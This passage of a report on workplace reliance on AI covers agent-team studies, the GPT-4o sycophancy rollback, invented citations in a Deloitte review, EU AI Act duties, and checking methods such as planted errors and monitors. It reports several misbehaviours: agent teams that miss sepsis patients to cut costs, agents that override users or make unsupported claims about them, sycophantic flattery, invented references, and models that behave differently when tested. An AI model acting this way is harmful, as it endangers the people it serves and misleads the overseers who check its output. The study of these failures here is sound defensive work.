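Behaviour can also change when a company has several copies of a model work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, one agent managed the project, divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

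In one task, the agents had to write a program to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and according to the instructions, a missed case would be fatal. The agents knew that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The program couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445 across all 100 patients. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

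With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The second task was to write a program that recommended news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Nobody could have predicted how a team would do either task from watching a single agent do it well, and anyone who judged by the effect of teamwork on the first task would have guessed wrong about the second.

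The sepsis runs suggest why. Each agent in a team mostly kept to its own part, so teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it once they had. Across all the models, a single agent's programs scored about 24 points higher than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They compare the teams' behaviour to diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander at an emergency leaves it to someone else to act.

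This explanation is plausible but not certain. An AI model identified the behaviours by reading transcripts, and it knew how each run had turned out, which may have coloured its judgement. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap. The researchers also built the tasks so that safety and cost would conflict, while in many offices they don't. (Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification closed most of the gap.)

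In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found related problems with models from OpenAI and Alibaba as well as Anthropic. They simulated four everyday situations in which people shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. A person who has one agent and shares it with nobody would have no chance to see this. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often real colleagues would have these problems or how soon they would step in.

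This doesn't mean that deployed agents usually behave badly. The scenarios were difficult by design, and in many workplace tasks there is nothing to gain from misconduct. But a company can't rely on a model's good behaviour in chat to predict what it will do with access to an email account. Tests of the agent itself are better evidence, but Bengio and colleagues report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a test before deployment can miss behaviour that appears afterwards.

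### When a familiar product changes

Even a belief about a system that was right at the time of purchase can become wrong after an update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter them. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people who were angry or acting rashly. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

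In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. It thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

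A company that tested ChatGPT in March would have learned little about how it behaved in the last week of April, even though its name, interface and price were the same. A contracts officer who asked it that week whether her reply to a supplier was firm enough might have got a yes whatever she had written.

Familiarity helped here, because people who knew ChatGPT's usual tone noticed the change within days. It would help much less if an update made the chatbot misread more notice periods without changing its tone, since a user who misses most errors would hardly notice the increase.

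Companies that connect their own software to a model can often choose a dated version, which the vendor doesn't alter. This only delays a change, because vendors eventually retire old versions. A company may also switch models itself, for example to save money.

### How much organisations check

The fourth link in the chain is partly about what organisations do after they buy an AI system. In July 2024, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries about their organisations' use of AI. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed everything it produced before using it. About as many said employees checked a fifth of it or less. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents were guessing at what many colleagues did. The figures also don't show how many of these organisations were careless, because some output, such as notes from a routine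 meeting, can sensibly be left unchecked.

Closer studies of single tools find something similar. In the survey that accompanied the study of the human resources search tool, 13 of 25 employees said they never or rarely clicked on the sources in its AI-written answers. In the interviews, however, employees described checking answers against sources and asking colleagues when in doubt. Both may be accurate, since people could check only the few answers that worry them. Employees rated their trust in the new tool at 3.92 out of 5, slightly above the 3.72 they gave the old search system. The sample is far too small to represent a company with over 300,000 employees.

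Better figures on testing and monitoring come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospitals, which covers predictive models that estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used such models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. In 2024, about four in five of the hospitals that used the models reported evaluating their accuracy, and a similar share reported monitoring them afterwards.

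Nobody uses a model of patient deterioration at home, so familiarity from private life can't explain why well over a third of these hospitals had not reported testing accuracy on their own data in 2023. More likely reasons are a lack of staff time or money and confidence in the vendor, all of which could apply equally to a company that buys a chatbot. Hospitals are also used to regulation and to the idea that an error can kill someone, so an ordinary office may well test less than they do.

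### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In a well-known failure of checking, Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, gave the Australian government a report citing works that didn't exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. After the department published the review in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false citations. One was to a book supposedly by a law professor at his own university, on a subject outside her field.

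A corrected version appeared in October 2025. It removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and it disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

No public document describes how the consultants who wrote the review had used AI before, at home or at work, so there is no documented evidence that familiarity with chatbots led them to trust the tool too much. Deadlines could explain the errors just as well, as could each reviewer assuming that somebody else had looked up the references. According to the corrected version, the department itself had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, so this was not a case of shadow AI.

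Checking failed at both organisations. Deloitte delivered the review with false references, and the department published it. The person who caught them did so because he knew the subject, which fits the experiments in which skill at the task protected people better than anything else.

### Whether familiarity leads to weaker monitoring

The least tested part of the chain from personal use to checking is the link between staff familiarity with an AI product and how closely the organisation monitors it. No known data address this link, and the surveys cover either private use or monitoring, but not both.

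The closest evidence is indirect. Infrequent users in Korst and Puntoni's survey reported tighter restrictions, which is consistent with the chain from personal use to workplace adoption to checking, but restricting use isn't the same as monitoring. Wu and colleagues' findings on developers' safeguards concern individuals, so they are weak evidence of what a company decides.

Familiarity could even strengthen monitoring. Employees who know a product well may notice when it changes, as ChatGPT's users did, and can suggest what to test. A company whose staff all use chatbots may also have more people who can build a monitoring system.

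A direct study would measure how many employees used a product privately before their company bought it, then record what the company tested and monitored over the next year. It would have to compare companies of similar size that are in the same industry and use the product in similar ways. A bank, for example, employs many chatbot users and also has regulators who require monitoring, so a simple survey could easily find that familiarity goes with more monitoring for that reason alone.

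### What EU law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to monitor AI systems, regardless of how familiar they are with those systems. It distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The contracts officer's company would be a deployer.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems generally, including ordinary chatbots. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to take measures so that staff who work with AI know enough about it, given their training and the setting in which they use it. A year of private use might count towards that knowledge, but Nirschl and colleagues found that ChatGPT users knew little about their own data, which suggests that it wouldn't be enough.

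Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much ("automation bias"). Providers can leave some of the oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

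Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell workers before it uses a high-risk system in their workplace. The article doesn't explicitly require a deployer to test a system on its own cases before using it.

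In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the amendments entered into force on 27 July and made AI literacy an obligation of means, which requires a company to make a proper effort but not to guarantee the result. The EU also considered making literacy purely voluntary but decided against it.

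The larger change delayed the rules on high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the Act, the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

| Duty | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | In force, in its amended form |
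| Articles 14 and 26, for uses in Annex III | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for products in Annex I | AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Most office chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules. Summarising supplier contracts isn't among the uses in Annex III, so the officer's company would have no duty under Article 26 to monitor the summaries, even after December 2027. Its main duty under these three articles is to see that she knows enough about the chatbot to use it properly.

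That could change if the human resources manager, who has had good results with the chatbot at home, started using it to rank job applicants. Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that a deployer who repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. The company would then be responsible for much more than monitoring, including designing the system for human oversight as Article 14 requires. It might not realise this if the manager thought of the chatbot as the same one she had always used.

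## Measures that keep people and organisations checking

The law leaves oversight of most office chatbots to the companies that use them, so a company that wants careful checking has to arrange it. It can train staff, change what they see on the screen, plant errors to see whether anyone catches them, or decide who tests the product and who is responsible for its mistakes. None of these measures affects the first link, from home use to work use, and few employers would want to break it.

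Researchers have run randomised experiments on changes to the on-screen interface and on how trained people respond to bad advice, and airports have long-running records of planted errors. But the case for the organisational measures rests mostly on reasoning from costs and error rates.

### Training

Training can act on the second and third links by correcting beliefs that people bring from home and teaching them which output needs a check. Interest in training doctors grew partly out of a finding by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, that doctors who could consult a language model did worse than the model alone. One proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked skill in prompting it.

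*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

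| ChatGPT's suggestions | Score for diagnostic reasoning | Share of cases with the right top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Without planted errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| With errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The errors probably did more harm than these averages suggest, because three of the six cases contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in top diagnoses on the other three was about 37 points. Using the suggestions was also optional, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

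The trial therefore shows that doctors remain susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show how much the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. It also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good suggestions rather than from being misled by bad ones.

Two other studies have the same limitation. All 60 doctors in the randomised trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had received training in AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI before using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose overall (65 improved and 26 got worse), but they did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

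A better trial would randomise the training as well as the errors, and would report results on correct suggestions too, since a course that made doctors suspicious of everything would lead them to reject good advice along with bad. At $40 an hour, 20 hours of training for a department of 200 people would cost $160,000, so a company has reason to want that evidence first. Teaching people the subject may be a better use of the time than teaching them about AI, because there is stronger evidence that skill at the task protects people from AI errors.

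### Prompts and warnings on the screen

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes users think before they continue. Medicine and aviation have long used similar devices, such as checklists. Cognitive forcing functions act on the third link because they prompt some thought regardless of what the user believes about the product.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed AI-written work on five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw the AI's plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a fault that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

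Participants rated how close the work was to being ready, answered a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who got the assumptions prompt accepted flawed work least often, and those who got the what-if prompt accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed detectably from the control group, which is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to add a prompt at all.

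In an appendix that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group, the reverse of their order in the main results. The appendix also reverses a second result, with people judging flawed work more accurately than sound work. Both reversals would disappear if the statistical model had predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, and accuracy would then be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group. The benefit of the assumptions prompt over no prompt is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

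The prompts seem to have had few downsides. The groups reported similar workloads, and no group rejected sound work detectably more often than another. However, Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the prompts that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating. Users also judged poorly what helped them, rating the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not detectably reduce overreliance.

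The odds that someone changed their rating after the prompt fell by about 30% for each extra point on a five-point scale of familiarity with generative AI (p = .048). Long-time users may therefore respond less to such prompts. But familiarity did not predict how accurately people judged the work, so some of those who kept their first rating were probably right to.

A simpler approach is to put a warning under each answer. For *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots of chatbot answers to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw screenshots that also had labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short message recommending that they check the answer elsewhere. This group reported a stronger intention to verify the answers (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale) but almost the same intention to rely on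 them (4.97 against 5.03).

People may not act on these intentions. The experiment's closest measure of behaviour was whether participants opened a panel with information about sources. Of those who saw the warnings, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance. The answers contained no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would help people find any. The warnings did slightly lower people's trust in these correct answers.

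Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more checking, since Pyae found no detectable relation between the two. More of Pyae's respondents said they always verified facts (68%) than numbers (52%) or creative ideas (37%). A warning under every answer doesn't reflect these differences, and users may soon stop reading it. Ibrahim and colleagues would like models to express doubt only where they are likely to be wrong, which would point people to the answers worth checking. But they say current models can't do this reliably. Even pointing people to the right evidence may not be enough, since highlighting made no detectable difference in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

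### Planted errors

Seeded errors are known faults that an organisation mixes into real work to see whether people catch them. Many airports do this with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Typically 1% to 4% of bags get such an image. When a screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the item was planted.

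Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure a screener's skill. Reliability, in this sense, is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in skill instead of chance. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

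r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390, according to the formula.

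If a contracts officer reads 20 summaries a week and her company plants an error in 3% of them, she will see about 30 planted errors a year and take more than three years to see 100. A department of 20 such officers would reach 100 in about two months. If they caught 80 of the 100, the company would know the department's detection rate to within about 8 percentage points, but it still couldn't rank the officers fairly, because each would have seen only about five planted errors.

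The scores also have to reflect how well people find real faults. The airport tested this nearly 1,200 times by sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to catch these items. This result is reassuring because, in an earlier study, screeners at an international airport thought that roughly a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

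Organisations can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones people miss. Suppose the officers catch 60% of planted errors and report 30 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the officers missed about 20 of them.

The airport records show that planted images measure detection, but not that planting improves it, because there was no comparison with screeners who saw none. It is reasonable to expect some improvement, since people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and planting makes faults more common. Planting also provides quick feedback, which a chatbot's user often lacks. And if the officer's manager sees her score, missing a planted error reflects badly on her, so she has a reason to check even if she believes the chatbot is nearly always right.

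Several AI studies have planted errors to measure how well people check AI output, including the trial in Pakistan and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that workplaces plant errors regularly, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. An investigator would alter the AI's answers by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. In one demonstration, a hidden instruction led GPT-4o mini to link a heart sound to the wrong disorder and give a plausible explanation. Staff who missed a planted error would get a warning at first, and a course if they kept missing errors.

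Hunter and colleagues did not test whether this proposal works, and they list ways it could go wrong. A planted error could reach a patient or a customer before anyone stops it, so for some work, such as the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Staff may become anxious or start rejecting good advice. They may also switch to unmonitored AI tools on the web, which would increase shadow AI.

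Planted errors could also put people off a useful product. In Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people worked with an AI system that made diagrams, and the researchers set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used it less. A company that plants errors in 3% of summaries would add far fewer, and it could limit the damage by telling staff straight away which errors were planted. (Errors on easy tasks did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones, unlike in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments with mathematics problems.)

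### Acceptance tests and retests

An acceptance test is a trial of a product on the buyer's own tasks, with a pass mark the buyer sets beforehand. It acts mainly on the fourth link, because it replaces the good impression the manager formed using a chatbot at home with a measured error rate. If the company tells staff the result, the test can also act on the second link, because an officer who believes the chatbot gets 95 in 100 notice periods right can learn that the figure is 80.

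The contracts department could test the chatbot on old contracts that its lawyers have already read closely, so that it knows the right answers. If one contract in 50 contains an automatic price increase, a random selection of 150 will include about three, too few to estimate reliably how often the chatbot finds that clause. The company could add 60 contracts known to contain the clause. If the chatbot found it in all 60, the company could rule out a miss rate above about 5%.

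Staff should also do part of the test using the chatbot as they would at work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse with the 85% accurate system than the system would have done alone, so a buyer can't infer from a product's accuracy how accurately staff will work with it. Ideally, other staff would review the same contracts without the chatbot. Otherwise, a manager may reject a product for missing 5% of clauses when people working alone miss 10%.

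If preparing and grading each of the 210 contracts takes half an hour, at $60 an hour the test costs the company $6,300. The company can reuse most of that work. When the vendor updates the model, or the company changes the chatbot's instructions or documents, someone can run the same contracts through it and compare the answers with the stored ones. If the chatbot got six contracts wrong last time and gets 18 wrong now, harder contracts can't be the cause, because the contracts haven't changed.

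A retest finds only the kinds of failure it covers. OpenAI tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it but had no test for sycophancy. A company should therefore add a case to its test whenever someone finds a new kind of error in daily work.

### Sampling by people who did not choose the tool

An acceptance test can't cover contracts that arrive later, so the company also needs to review a sample of current work. This review acts on the third and fourth links. A manager who argued for buying the chatbot has a reason to see its errors as minor, so the choice of reviewer matters. Airports address a similar problem by recruiting people from outside the checkpoint to run covert tests. A smaller company could ask a lawyer from another department who had no part in the purchase to review the sample.

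The reviewer should pick the contracts at random, since staff may choose the ones they checked. She should also read each contract and write down its unusual clauses before she sees the chatbot's list. If she starts from the list, she may miss whatever it leaves out, as the students in Skitka's experiment did with their automated aid.

Sampling can also measure how well people check. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing how often people rely on output with how often it is correct. If the officers accept 98% of correct summaries and 95% of wrong ones, they are hardly telling them apart, even if most of the summaries they approve are correct. A company could calculate these figures by keeping the chatbot's original summary alongside the version the officer approved.

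### Making someone answerable

Naming a person who answers for errors affects the third link by changing incentives. It also affects the fourth if that person decides whether the company keeps the product. In the earlier notice-period example, if 10% of answers are wrong, the officer has a reason to spend $5 of her time on a check only if she bears at least 31% of the $200 loss, or about $63 per error.

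An employer could instead make checking less of a burden for her. If she bears only a tenth of the loss, a check saves her $1.60, so she will check if she values the time and effort it takes at less than that. She might if her manager counted checking as part of her workload instead of expecting as many summaries as the chatbot can produce. If her employer made her answerable without giving her time to check, she would probably sign everything, or avoid the chatbot even where it would help.

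Responsibility also has to be specific. If an officer, her manager and a lawyer each approve a contract summary, each may assume that one of the others read the contract. A company could make the officer responsible for checking the notice period and the lawyer for checking for missing clauses, and record who checked what.

### When more checking makes things worse

A serious objection to these measures is that checking can use up the time the chatbot saves. Suppose an officer takes 60 minutes to summarise a contract herself and 10 minutes with the chatbot. If she then spends 45 minutes reading the contract in full, the chatbot saves her only 5 minutes. A company might do better without the chatbot once it has also paid for licences and training.

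People can also check less carefully when they have too much to check, which may be why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Officers who check every summary, for example, might get so tired that they catch only 10% of errors. If they instead checked a quarter of the summaries carefully enough to catch 60% of the errors in them, they would catch 15% of all errors.

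The right response depends on how common errors are and what they cost. In an invented example, a company uses a chatbot to summarise 1,000 contracts a month. The chatbot leaves an important clause out of 20 summaries, and each uncaught omission costs $5,000. Reading a contract in full costs $100 and finds 80% of omissions. An automated monitor flags 90% of the faulty summaries but also 5% of the sound ones.

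| What the company does each month | Full readings | Cost of reading | Expected loss from omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reads every contract | 1,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Reads a random 50 | 50 | $5,000 | $96,000 | $101,000 |
| Reads what the monitor flags | 67 | $6,700 | $28,000 | $34,700 |

Reading every contract costs more than it saves, even if the officers never tire. If reading 1,000 contracts a month tired them so much that they found only 40% of omissions, the total would rise to $160,000.

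The random sample in the table catches less than one omission a month, but it can reveal a change in the omission rate. If an update raised the rate from 2% to 10%, the monthly loss would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. The sample would then have about a 98% chance of finding at least one omission that month, and would find four on average. Sampling is therefore a good answer to the objection when errors tend to recur and the company can tolerate a few of them while it finds the cause. When one error could do irreversible harm, as with an agent that can delete a customer database, the company needs a check before each such action, or should not give the agent that power.

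The automated monitor does best in the example, although the table does not include its running cost. About 27% of the summaries it flags are faulty, compared with 2% of all summaries. The officers therefore read far fewer contracts and find errors in a larger share of them, which should help them stay alert.

Automated monitoring works well when the company can state exactly what counts as a failure. A simple program can confirm that a cited clause exists, that the clause contains the number of days given in the summary, or that an email is going to an approved address. It is harder to specify what makes a clause unusual for this company. The company could use a second chatbot to look for unusual clauses, but it may miss the same ones as the first if it runs on the same model and lacks the same information about the company's standard terms.

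The monitor can also become another system that people trust without checking. In the example, it passes two faulty summaries a month, and nobody would know if an update raised that to 20. For another $5,000 a month, a reviewer could check 50 randomly chosen summaries that the monitor had passed against their contracts. She would usually find no faults if the monitor was passing two faulty summaries a month, but would have more than a 50% chance of finding at least one if it was passing 20.
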